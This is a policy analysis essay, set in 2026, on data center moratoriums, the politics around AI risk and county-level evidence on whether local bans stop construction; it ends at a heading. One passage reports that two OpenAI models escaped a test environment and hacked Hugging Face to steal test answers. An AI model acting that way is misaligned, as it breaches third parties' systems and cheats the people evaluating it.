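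The complaint that data centers waste electricity is more persuasive if AI is useless. But a campaigner who tells a county board that the campus will burn gas to run useless chatbots can't easily add that the chatbots' successors may overpower humanity. Masley worries that people who hear often enough that AI is useless will refuse to consider that it may be dangerous. He also thinks the claim that AI is useless is getting harder to defend, given what models can do in 2026. He objects to AI-risk advocates repeating false claims about water to win allies, though he knows of no AI safety group that does.

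The camps have cooperated better on specific laws. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which went on strike in 2023 partly to limit AI, endorsed Wiener's SB 1047 the following year. The union could want some control over the industry without sharing his fears about catastrophe.

### Republican opponents

Republican critics of the industry share some of the coalition's concerns. Josh Hawley, who endorsed a federal moratorium in November, had earlier put lost jobs "at the top of the list" of AI's risks and worked with Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, on a bill to track job losses. He has also called child safety the most immediate issue. In the spring, he said Sanders's proposal was getting at "the real concern people have". Hawley and Elizabeth Warren, who agree on little else, have both warned about how much money and political power a few technology companies hold. Understanding AI also counts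 Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, as a potential ally.

President Trump, the leader of their party, has accused communities that block data centers of choosing poverty, TechRadar (2026) reported. Republican voters are less hostile to data centers than Democrats, but the gap varies by poll. Gallup found that 39 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats strongly opposed a local data center. In a July poll that asked about development within three miles of home, 33 percent of Trump voters and 53 percent of Kamala Harris voters were opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*.

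For now, Republican politicians can support data centers without losing most of the Republican voters who oppose them. Exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans who voted in November opposed a data center in their area, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their party's candidates.

### Where the partners' interests part

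A temporary halt to construction suits nearly everyone in the coalition, as do rules that make companies disclose what they plan to build. The partners disagree about when the halt should end.

In the example of the 500 MW campus on farmland, ratepayer groups get what they want if the developer pays for its own substation and power plant. If the plant uses solar with batteries instead of gas, some of the climate campaigners can drop their opposition too. If the county refuses anyway and the developer builds in the next one, the neighbors are satisfied. In each case the AI company still gets its 500 MW, perhaps a year late.

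Factories that make servers and electrical gear for data centers face almost no opposition, according to a Wired report cited by Understanding AI. Their neighbors see them as ordinary employers, even though these factories matter to anyone who wants to slow AI.

AI-risk advocates might also be the first to leave the alliance. If Congress required companies to get government approval before training any model more powerful than today's, many of the advocates would have what they wanted and could accept hundreds of new data centers running approved models. The neighbors would still have to live with the noise and possibly pay for the power lines.

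## The case that this is the wrong tool for AI safety

Some critics of data center moratoriums also want governments to slow AI or regulate it strictly. Masley, who fears advanced AI, suspects that the backlash against data centers does nothing for AI safety and may harm it. Nat Purser, who wrote the Asterisk essay on Sanders's bill, works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge and wants Congress to regulate AI models directly. Both doubt that moratoriums would delay AI much. They also argue that, however long the delay, a campaign against data centers could make it harder to pass laws about AI models.

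### How a moratorium could backfire

A writer worried about AI risk responded in March, just before Sanders introduced his bill. The writer gave the senator credit for talking about the right things, including the loss of human control, but expected most people to see a ban as an environmental measure whatever he intended, because the public already associates opposition to data centers with water and electricity. AI safety would then be linked to some weak environmental claims and to the populist left, and later proposals to limit compute would have to overcome that reputation. The writer pointed to David Sacks, the investor who became President Trump's AI adviser, as a product of the technology industry's earlier backlash against progressives.

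Purser was less sure of the outcome but also worried that Sanders's bill might turn AI safety into a left-wing issue just when it needed support from both parties. Sanders's written statement began with the environment and electricity costs, went on to jobs, and came to AI safety last. The bill's conditions for ending the halt included both union labor and government review of AI products, a mix Purser called "a progressive policy grab bag". Purser thought the bill might also prompt Republicans to think more seriously about AI than the Trump administration had.

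Masley mainly worries that politicians who oppose data centers will get the credit for being tough on AI. He imagines one candidate who wants heavy regulation of AI companies to prevent a catastrophe and another who wants to ban data centers, and he thinks voters would now see the second as tougher on AI. A politician who has backed a ban has visibly done something about AI, so a later proposal to regulate frontier models may seem like an unnecessary second AI bill. Voters have limited attention for AI, and data centers could use up most of it. Masley says he doesn't know whether this will happen, and he allows that the public could get both kinds of law.

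He thinks it would be a bad trade because local bans mostly affect deployment. AI would become slower and more expensive for ordinary users while the companies went on training better models, so the public would have a worse idea of what those models could do. He also thinks regulators are lucky that frontier training needs a few enormous campuses. If opposition pushed companies to spread their chips among many smaller buildings, governments would find it harder to know where training was happening.

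There is also a left-wing version of this case. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls moratoriums "a massive strategic blunder for the Left" that would probably worsen the concentration of wealth they are supposed to stop. For example, companies with data centers already running could charge more for scarce computing capacity, while new competitors would have nowhere to build. The essay recommends democratic oversight of how AI develops. Jacobin also published the argument for using a moratorium as leverage.

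Brookings argues more narrowly, in a July commentary, that a pause is useful only if officials spend the time collecting data and negotiating with companies and residents. Estimates of environmental harm vary widely because companies don't disclose the relevant figures. Brookings would require audits or public reporting, as well as enforceable protection for ratepayers. These are sensible rules for data centers, but a company could follow all of them and still train a dangerous model.

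### Republican moratoriums

The fear that moratoriums would become a left-wing cause seems less justified now than in March. Even then, Morgan Scarboro of MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, saw "no clear partisan divide", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) later named both Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, as critics who call AI a threat to working people.

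Texas is the clearest example. In November 2025, Governor Abbott said he wanted the state to be an "epicenter of AI development". By September 2026, six weeks before an election, he was widening his pause on data centers. President Trump called the pause a mistake, and Abbott defended it (Jones, 2026, *Texas Gov. Abbott defends data center pause*). So Republicans now disagree among themselves as well as with Democrats.

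But Abbott's pause had nothing to do with AI safety. He demanded that data centers "pay their own way, protect our grid and water" (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). His audit of developers covers electricity, water, local effects, ownership and tax breaks. Senator Hawley would end a national halt in exchange for a guarantee on electricity rates. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, by contrast, included a review of AI products among their conditions. The critics seem to have been right that popular moratoriums would do little to spread concern about AI risk, though wrong that only the left would support them.

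There is also little sign that Sanders's bill turned the Trump administration against AI safety. The administration did more to inspect frontier models after March than before, probably mainly because of what the models could do. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

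In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

A week later, on July 28, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist yet. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated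 AI development".

The statement did not call for an immediate slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause". The signers want to be able to slow AI development later, with someone outside the companies checking that everyone complies.

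The signers included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi relays a rough count that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed on the first day. Senior researchers were much more likely to sign than other employees.

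Some people who fear AI found it too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants a far stronger response, called it "softpedaling". He said officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this much about whether it would collapse.

Although the statement doesn't mention data centers or electricity, some opponents dismissed it as allying with people who oppose data centers, according to Zvi. The March writer had predicted this kind of attack, but two of the leading AI companies supported the statement anyway. The critics could reply that it did well because its organizers avoided the subject of data centers. Amodei probably wouldn't sign a petition against data centers that his company is waiting for.

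Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the call to slow AI as passing from skeptics, academics and data center opponents to the people running the companies. That is a fair account of the order of events, but the earlier campaign didn't necessarily cause the later one, and the signers gave their own reasons.

### Three replies

The best-known reply is that an industry that took Sanders's moratorium bill seriously would accept moderate rules to avoid it. Brad Carson made his "plan B is Bernie" remark in March, just after the White House proposed a legislative framework with limited regulation of AI and a ban on states passing their own rules. The framework was still only a proposal in July, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws.

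The threat of a halt only works if companies think one is reasonably likely. Masley doubts that they do, since they seem to spend little of their revenue on fighting the backlash and mostly build elsewhere. Brookings describes more alarm in the industry, with AI companies' backers aware that the local movement could shape national policy and spending more on politics in response. One super PAC, Leading the Future, started with $140 million. But the industry's money has also gone into campaigns against supporters of strict AI regulation, so if its donors fear a moratorium, that fear hasn't yet led them to welcome rules on AI models.

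Another reply is that demanding a lot widens the range of ideas that politicians will discuss. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues in general terms that advocates gain little by asking for less, because California's SB 1047 was a fairly modest safety bill and still met fierce opposition and failed. Better Future Media's *Data center resistance movement*, written by supporters of the local campaigns, credits the campaigns with forcing politicians to talk about AI within a few months.

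The March critic partly agreed. Ideally, the critic thought, Sanders's bill would bring the idea of a pause into mainstream debate and then fail, which is roughly what has happened so far. But opponents can quote the demand for a pause against everyone who favors regulation, including people who would settle for basic reporting rules.

Campaigns against data centers also may not draw attention to the risks of superintelligence. The pressure that Better Future Media describes was about AI's effects on labor, the environment and society, and some allies would prefer to leave out other concerns. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), from security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, urges organizers to campaign against concentrated wealth and power and to avoid "hyperbolic discussion of AI superintelligence".

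One AI-risk advocate has proposed a way around this. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, a June 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests joining the local campaigns and adding a clause on AI models to the bans they write, such as one forbidding companies to offer untested models to county residents. The advocate expects a legal fight over the county's authority to do that but doesn't much mind, because people would at least start asking what an untested model is. A commenter objected that opposing data centers can make sense for neighbors but not for people worried about the whole world, who gain little if the data centers are built elsewhere. The clause could also put the ban itself at risk in court, which neighbors who only want to stop a campus might not welcome.

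The simplest reply is that legislators can pass both kinds of law. New York has a statewide pause and one of the country's strongest frontier AI safety laws. In September, seven weeks after the pause began, the sponsors of that safety law and of similar laws in Illinois and California called on AI companies to agree immediately on a way to pace development, with outsiders checking compliance (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Sanders hasn't treated his own bill as enough either. When Trump ordered a voluntary review of frontier models in June, Sanders complained that it did "almost nothing to protect Americans" and said Congress must act (California Insider, *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models*).

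### Crowding out or leverage

Masley and Carson make opposite predictions. If moratoriums crowd out rules for AI models, politicians who have supported a moratorium should become less likely to work on those rules. If moratoriums provide leverage, the rules should get easier to pass as a moratorium becomes more likely.

A survey experiment could test part of this. Researchers would tell half of the respondents that their senator had voted for a data center moratorium, then ask everyone how much they still wanted a law on testing AI models. If the respondents who were told about the vote wanted the law less, that would support Masley. Researchers could also compare states after a few years. New York got its pause and Maine didn't, so they could check whether Maine's legislators went on to propose more rules for AI models than New York's did. Two states are far too few for a firm answer, but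 Brookings counted at least 15 that had considered pauses by July. To test whether moratoriums create leverage, researchers could look for lobbyists who dropped their opposition to a bill regulating AI models when a moratorium was about to pass, or for an explicit offer to trade one for the other.

The events of 2026 provide weaker evidence. New York counts against the strongest form of crowding out, but the state passed its model law before the pause, so its example can't show whether a pause makes the next such law harder to pass. The AI Policy Institute's poll, in which safety guardrails reduced opposition to a data center, suggests that some voters treat AI rules as a partial substitute for blocking construction. Blocking construction might also reduce voters' demand for AI rules, which would support Masley's case.

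Center for American Progress Action, a progressive advocacy group, offers an example of the politics he fears. Many members of Congress who voted for a House bill with a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation are now running on "local control" of data centers. The group has an interest in embarrassing them, and a vote for a huge budget bill is weak evidence of support for any one clause in it. Still, these candidates can present themselves as tough on data centers after voting to block state rules for AI.

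Data-center opponents' leverage has been easiest to see on electricity. In March, the White House brought technology leaders to Washington to commit to paying for the power they use, and by late July a bill to protect ratepayers had advanced in the House. Commitments on model safety had other causes. Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on September 29, after what Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. Trump backed more data centers the same day, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026), so the accord hardly looks like a concession to their opponents.

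On this evidence, the two campaigns have mostly run separately. Data center opponents have won concessions on electricity, and AI-risk advocates have gained most when a model did something alarming. Neither campaign seems to have done much to crowd out the other or give it leverage so far, though both effects could grow if Congress seriously considers a national halt.

### What the critics would do instead

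The critics' most developed alternative is to test models before release. Purser wants Congress to protect employees who report dangers and to fund an AI safety institute that could require evaluations of frontier models. The existing federal body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, relies on agreements with companies. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it evaluate their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

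Trump's June 2 order set up a broader voluntary framework under which the government could have access to a model for up to 30 days before release (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* attributes the change to industry pushback, including from David Sacks.

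The government then kept the framework secret. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it in September. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the framework would require a company to limit its own employees' access to the model during the 30 days. This would restrict internal use, which Sanders's conditions do not restrict, but only for a month.

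The reviews aren't always voluntary in practice. In June, the government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for several weeks. But no law requires tests of every frontier model, and the September accord doesn't create one. Basu describes the accord as a one-page document that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and that Trump considers "morally binding". It mentions future laws only vaguely, and Amodei called it just "a start".

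Tools for a coordinated slowdown are at an earlier stage. Anthropic called for a global mechanism in June, and Altman said in July that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But the accord that month covered each company's own controls and set no shared limit on the pace of development.

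The March writer proposes the most ambitious alternative, a treaty modeled on nuclear non-proliferation that would ban the development of superintelligence and set up international monitoring of data center compute. Countries would declare their large computing sites, and inspectors would check what was there and whether anyone was using it for a forbidden training run. Inspection would depend on training staying in a few large, visible places, which is why Masley worries about scattering it. He makes an exception for one kind of moratorium, a national halt with strict export controls to stop China from catching up, which he thinks might be good policy.

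A treaty looks far off. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) says American officials promoted "the rejection of global governance" at an AI summit in India in February. The G20 countries, including China, have since endorsed a non-binding American framework that recommends light regulation and no new regulatory agencies.

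## The case for building without delay

The Trump administration and most AI companies want data centers built faster. Their allies include the Data Center Coalition (the industry's trade association), free-market think tanks such as the R Street Institute, and a few Democrats in Congress. Some of them acknowledge the danger from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, endorsed the July statement on pacing AI development, though both are still adding computing capacity. Supporters make four main arguments, which rest on different assumptions, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

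### Competition with China

When New York paused data center permits, Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said, "China wins." The R Street Institute's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* quoted him with approval. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the institute, thinks Sanders's bill might as well be called the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act", according to Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers*. Two former senators, Republican Saxby Chambliss and Democrat Kent Conrad, warned Congress against "misguided panic" in Roll Call's *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026).

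Supporters of the buildout argue that American companies are ahead largely because they have more of the best chips, which are useless without buildings and electricity. China has less access to those chips but can build power plants quickly. If Americans refuse to power their chips, they give up their main advantage. Many people who worry about AI accept a version of this argument based on safety. They think that if someone is going to build dangerous AI anyway, the leading developer should be far enough ahead to slow down and test it.

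The argument assumes that China wouldn't slow down too, and that a halt would take more time than the United States can spare. If American companies were eight months ahead and a halt delayed them by three, they would still be ahead, though with less time for testing. If it delayed them by a year, they would lose the lead. Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress that China is "running several different AI races" at once. Chinese models lag behind American ones, but Chan still recommended that the government help with the data center buildout and control exports.

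Opponents can point out, as Masley does in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, that the export ban in Sanders's bill would cover China. AI-risk advocates also say there is no benefit to being first to build a system that nobody can control. But an export ban wouldn't affect the chips China already has or makes itself. States and counties can't ban exports, so the competition argument is stronger against a spread of local data-center bans than against the federal bill.

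### Scarce and expensive AI

If companies can't build enough data centers, AI will cost more or work less well. R Street suggests that companies might have to sell New Yorkers "special degraded products" or charge them extra, and that the country could miss out on life-saving inventions. It also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis finding that AI-related investment contributed more to economic growth in 2025 than information technology did during the dot-com boom. Morgan Stanley expects large technology companies to spend nearly $3 trillion on AI through 2028.

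The New York surcharge seems unlikely, because data centers in other states can serve New Yorkers. A national shortage is more plausible. Brookings expects demand for computing power to keep growing even if construction slows, and in that case prices would rise everywhere. A bank could probably pay them, but a small clinic might have to stop using AI to read scans. The growth figures measure spending on chips and buildings, so they give some idea of what the economy would lose if construction stopped, but not of how useful the finished data centers will be.

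Sanders replies that most of the gains will go to the owners of a few technology companies. Reason answers that nearly every American with a retirement account owns shares in some of those companies, although many people own very little. AI-risk advocates reply more convincingly that they would accept getting the benefits of AI a year or two late if the delay made a catastrophe even slightly less likely, because extinction would end those benefits for good. This argument depends on the delay making AI safer. During the delay, some people would also die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

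### Local taxes and construction work

Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, collects so much tax from them that it has cut residents' car tax. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute gave Reason this example. KOTA's *From New York to Texas, states should respect local control* (2026), an op-ed, likens places that pause data centers to nineteenth-century towns that turned away the railroad. In an August 31 post quoted in Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026), President Trump called data centers the "Golden Goose" and promised communities that accept them "far lower taxes and jobs all over the place".

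The argument assumes tax revenue exceeds the combined cost of tax breaks and public services. This may be true for a county but not for its state, because a state often gives up sales or income tax on a project while the county still collects property tax. Loudoun is also unusual, and a county with one campus shouldn't expect the same results.

Opponents say the gains are mostly imaginary. Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local elected officials, claims that "promised economic benefits rarely materialize" while tax breaks drain public budgets. That is too sweeping, given Loudoun, but state legislators seem to have become less willing to subsidize data centers. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, compared two sets of mostly state bills about data centers. About 98 of the 308 bills in the earlier set would have created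 or increased incentives, compared with about 54 of the 473 in the 2026 set. Many of those 54 were partly meant to reduce harm, for example by encouraging nuclear power. The legislators may have been responding more to angry voters than to budget figures.

Local tax revenue matters here because county commissioners decide many of these cases, and a lower car tax may persuade them more than anything a senator says about China. It doesn't make the models any safer, so it won't reassure someone who fears a catastrophe.

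### Rationing through politics

The broadest argument comes from *The problem with pausing data centers*, by Koopman and Frazier of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology. They say that pausing data centers is simply a way of pausing AI. In their view, limiting compute "rations progress through politics" and lets whoever issues the permits control the rationing, without buying time for safety.

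Koopman and Frazier cite as evidence the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, which just over 31,000 people signed. They say that in the three years since, companies sped up and "nothing fundamentally broke". They argue that people learn to make a technology safe by using it, and give the example of GPT-5, which they say makes things up 80 percent less often than an earlier OpenAI model. They also say that nobody, including the signers, ever proposed a workable set of rules that the pause would have allowed time for.

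This argument assumes AI will keep failing in small ways that people can fix as they go. Koopman and Frazier wrote in the spring that the troubling outcomes so far were human failures, "not systems escaping human control". That claim has been harder to defend since two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July. The break-in wasn't a catastrophe, and OpenAI learned from it, which fits Koopman and Frazier's account of how safety improves. But it happened in a test, so it is better evidence for careful testing than for quick release. Three years without a disaster is also weak evidence about future models, since the signers were mainly worried about systems more capable than any that existed in 2023.

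The complaint that there are no rules is out of date. Three states have frontier safety laws, and there is a proposal for a treaty with inspections, though such a treaty may not be workable.

Politics already affects who gets to build, since rezonings, utility contracts and tax breaks depend on public officials. Koopman and Frazier are right that permit offices are poorly placed to decide how fast AI should advance. That is a good reason to prefer an open decision by Congress, but they oppose that too. Frazier told Reason that a national halt would take away states and communities' say in what gets built within their borders.

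### Can bans be both futile and dangerous?

Supporters of rapid building often argue both that bans achieve nothing because the projects move and that bans threaten America's lead in AI. Schrager, in *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums*, calls states' control over data centers "largely an illusion" because another state will build what the first refuses. R Street predicts that firms will leave New York and that New York's pause will set back the whole nation. These claims are in tension, because the nation would lose almost nothing if the firms moved quickly and cheaply to a state like Ohio.

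But both claims can be true if moving is slow. A company that gives up a site after two years of studies and negotiations may need another year or more to reach the same point elsewhere. The campus still gets built despite the ban, but the country gets the computing power later. Schrager has a similar view. She calls such restrictions "friction" and expects them to reduce economic growth even where they don't control the technology.

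Developers can easily avoid one state's pause, but each additional pause leaves them fewer places to build, and the remaining states may run short of grid connections. Texas was an obvious place for New York's projects to go until it stopped connecting new data centers three weeks after New York's pause.

Both claims could also be true if the projects moved abroad. A ban would then weaken the United States without slowing AI worldwide, the outcome that buildout supporters and AI-risk advocates both have most reason to fear. Whether companies could move that much computing abroad is a separate question.

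Supporters of building can't use both claims against the same small ban without explaining which one they mean. Opponents have a similar problem if they say a county's pause will set back frontier AI and then reassure residents that it will hardly affect the country.

### Federal permitting and preemption

In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centers (The White House, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, 2025). The order could have only a limited effect, because state and local governments issue most of the permits.

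The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sent to Congress in March, went further. Its proposals would make it easier for developers to build or buy on-site power, while protecting households from higher electricity bills. They would also bar states from regulating AI development and override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens." But they would explicitly preserve state zoning laws and states' authority over where AI infrastructure goes, so a county could still refuse a data center. The effect on a pause like New York's, which uses environmental permits, is less clear.

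This combination could backfire on the industry. State legislators worried about AI could no longer pass laws on how companies develop it, so a moratorium on data-center construction would be one of the few tools they had left.

Since March, federal officials have mostly relied on persuasion. In July, Trump demanded that New York reverse its data-center pause, and Governor Hochul refused within hours (Stan, 2026, *Trump calls New York's data centre pause a 'terrible decision'*). Republican Senator Tom Cotton has proposed loosening federal rules for data centers that supply their own power. By September, the House had passed a bill about who pays for data centers' electricity, but News From The States reported little agreement on what to do next (2026, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*).

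Some supporters now want Trump to act alone. A week after the November elections, Overcash (2026) argued in *How Trump can fight data center bans* that the president already has the legal tools to override state moratoriums and should use them quickly. The Telecommunications Act of 1996, which limited local zoning power over cell towers, is a precedent for federal action, but Congress passed that law. A president acting alone would need to find the authority in existing statutes, and states would sue.

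In Reason's article on federalism, Christian Britschgi doubts that preemption will rescue a buildout this unpopular. He would rather rely on competition between states, some of which will want the investment. He disagrees with Overcash on this and is closer to Frazier, who defends local choice.

### Election spending

The largest pro-industry campaign network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state AI laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. It spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First, the rival network backed by Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*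 (Stan, 2026), Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

The networks became more cautious as data centers grew less popular. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most spent on any of these races was $4.8 million, which two groups linked to Leading the Future spent supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Even Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

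### The claim about Chinese influence

Trump has said of the opposition to data centers that "a big part of it is China". Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has blamed foreign propaganda, and Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate. *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* (Owen 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, accuses people linked to the Chinese Communist Party of amplifying the opposition while Beijing subsidizes its own data centers. As a precedent, FDD (2026), a think tank hawkish on China, points to Chinese accounts that posed as Texans in 2022 to oppose rare-earth processing plants.

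The best evidence that somebody in China tried to influence the data-center debate comes from OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (June 2026). It describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run by a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. The operators posed as Americans and posted comments and cartoons that blamed data centers for higher electricity costs, often with links to real news stories. But Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, said "the debate existed already" and that he saw no sign the operation had succeeded, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026).

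In August, the social network X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, searched for the posts and found 90, all from January. At least 59 of the accounts had no engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said in The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. He also concluded that this was the campaign OpenAI had already exposed, so the two announcements rest largely on the same evidence.

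The claims about money are weaker. Cotton's letter cited more than $2 billion from foreign-funded charities, but Masley traced that figure to European donors who had supported American climate and progressive groups for about a decade. A $39 million figure from the American Energy Institute has the same problem. Masley takes one network more seriously, a group of nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American Marxist who lives in Shanghai and promotes the Chinese government's views. Some of the people who run those nonprofits also lead the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small American party. In Prince George's County, Maryland, the party led a campaign that collected 20,000 signatures, and the county paused data center permits. Masley found no other case where the party had clearly changed the outcome, and no proof that Singham funds it.

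Brookings answered that such claims "miss the point that there is genuine public concern" about electricity rates, water and the environment. The evidence supports Brookings. Graphika, a company that tracks social media, told WIRED for *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* that Americans were leading the online opposition. Governor Abbott said his pause had nothing to do with China, even though he had every reason to blame a foreign culprit for a policy Trump disliked. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta, who spent years studying such campaigns at Stanford, still thinks platforms should remove the fake accounts, but warns that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact".

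Kevin O'Leary, an investor planning a 9 GW data center in Utah, called local opponents "proxies for the Chinese government" and named some of them on television. In late June, he admitted he had no evidence that they took Chinese money, and most of them sued him for defamation. By then, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* had reported that he was scaling back the project under public pressure.

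## Whether local and state bans stop construction

American local governments adopted 534 restrictions on data centers in the first ten months of 2026, about nine times as many as in all of 2025. Few are outright bans. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that most are pauses that give officials time to write development standards, and that most states had at least one by August. A pause makes building harder in one place for a while, but it slows AI only if the developer gives up, loses a lot of time, or can't find another county.

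### What the county records cover

The fullest evidence comes from a study by Miklian, a researcher at the University of Oslo, that covers January 2017 to October 2026. He listed 2,191 data center projects from four public sources and matched them by county to a separate inventory of local moratoria. After he removed records that were undated, still pending or about other industries, 603 restrictions remained, in 445 of the country's 3,222 counties. Nearly all are recent, and 548 were still active or extended in October.

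Miklian found no data center project in 256 of the 445 counties. A restriction there has no project to stop, though it may keep a developer from proposing one. Restrictions were more common in counties with a project (27 percent) than in counties without one (10 percent), and counties with a project tended to act fast. Among the counties where Miklian could compare the dates, 33 adopted their first restriction within six months of a project's announcement and nine did so in the six months after that.

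Residents can react that quickly only if they hear about a project. By the month a project first appeared in the records, journalists had reported on it in 60 percent of counties with at least three local news outlets and in 40 percent of counties with fewer. When reporters gave the date of an upcoming hearing or vote, residents typically had 12 days' notice.

### Did fewer projects break ground?

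Miklian knew the county and announcement month for 898 projects. For 110 of them, a local government in the county adopted a restriction in the month of the announcement or the five months after it. By October 2026, builders had started work on 18 of those 110 projects (16 percent) and 370 of the other 788 (47 percent).

Much of that gap comes from the age of the projects. Developers announced 86 of the 110 in 2026, so Miklian could follow them for ten months at most. A campus announced in May would probably not be under construction by October, even in a county that wanted it. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their reported size, the gap fell from 31 percentage points to 7.9, with a 95 percent interval from 16.8 points fewer starts to 2 points more. Early restrictions may therefore prevent or delay many projects, or they may do nothing. In the introduction,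 Miklian says early restrictions are the most likely to halt construction, which is more than this estimate can support.

More time will help, because only 15 of the restricted projects had been public for a full year. The matching is also a problem, because Miklian matched projects to restrictions by county and most of the restrictions cover less than a county. Of the 175 pairings of a project with a local rule, 80 involved a city's rule and only 39 a county's. A city's pause doesn't apply to farmland outside the city limits, so some of the 110 "restricted" projects were probably never restricted. Independence, Missouri, exempted a data center that the cloud company Nebius already had under review, but that project is still counted among the 110. Mistakes like this tend to make restrictions look weaker than they are. Without the Independence project, the estimated gap grows to 8.8 points,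 though the interval still just includes zero.

### Restrictions with and without protest

Miklian found, contrary to expectation, that restrictions worked better where residents had not organized beforehand. Builders had started 17 of 71 projects in counties with a recorded protest or other opposition before the first restriction, and one of 39 in counties with none on record. After the same adjustments as before, projects in the first group were 1.4 percentage points less likely to have started than projects elsewhere, and those in the second group were 20 points less likely. The interval for the difference between the two groups runs from about 7 to 31 points, so chance alone doesn't easily explain it.

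Miklian explains that residents often organize only after a developer has filed an application, when a moratorium on new applications is too late to stop the project. In March 2026, Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for data centers of 20 MW or more for 180 days. Two projects already seeking permits, an expansion by DC Blox and another Nebius site, could continue under the old rules. The pause gave residents a say over future data centers but did not stop those two. A council is more likely to act before developers file if it doesn't wait for protests.

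The evidence for this is weak, though it is plausible and fits the way permits protect a developer from later rule changes. The contrast depends on how completely four sources recorded protests. In one check, language models compared 100 records from an opposition tracker with their source excerpts and found full support for the group named in only seven. Counties with no recorded protest may also be ones that few journalists cover, which could lead researchers to miss construction starts there too. If they missed just three or four starts among the 39 projects, the true contrast would be much smaller.

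### Cancellations

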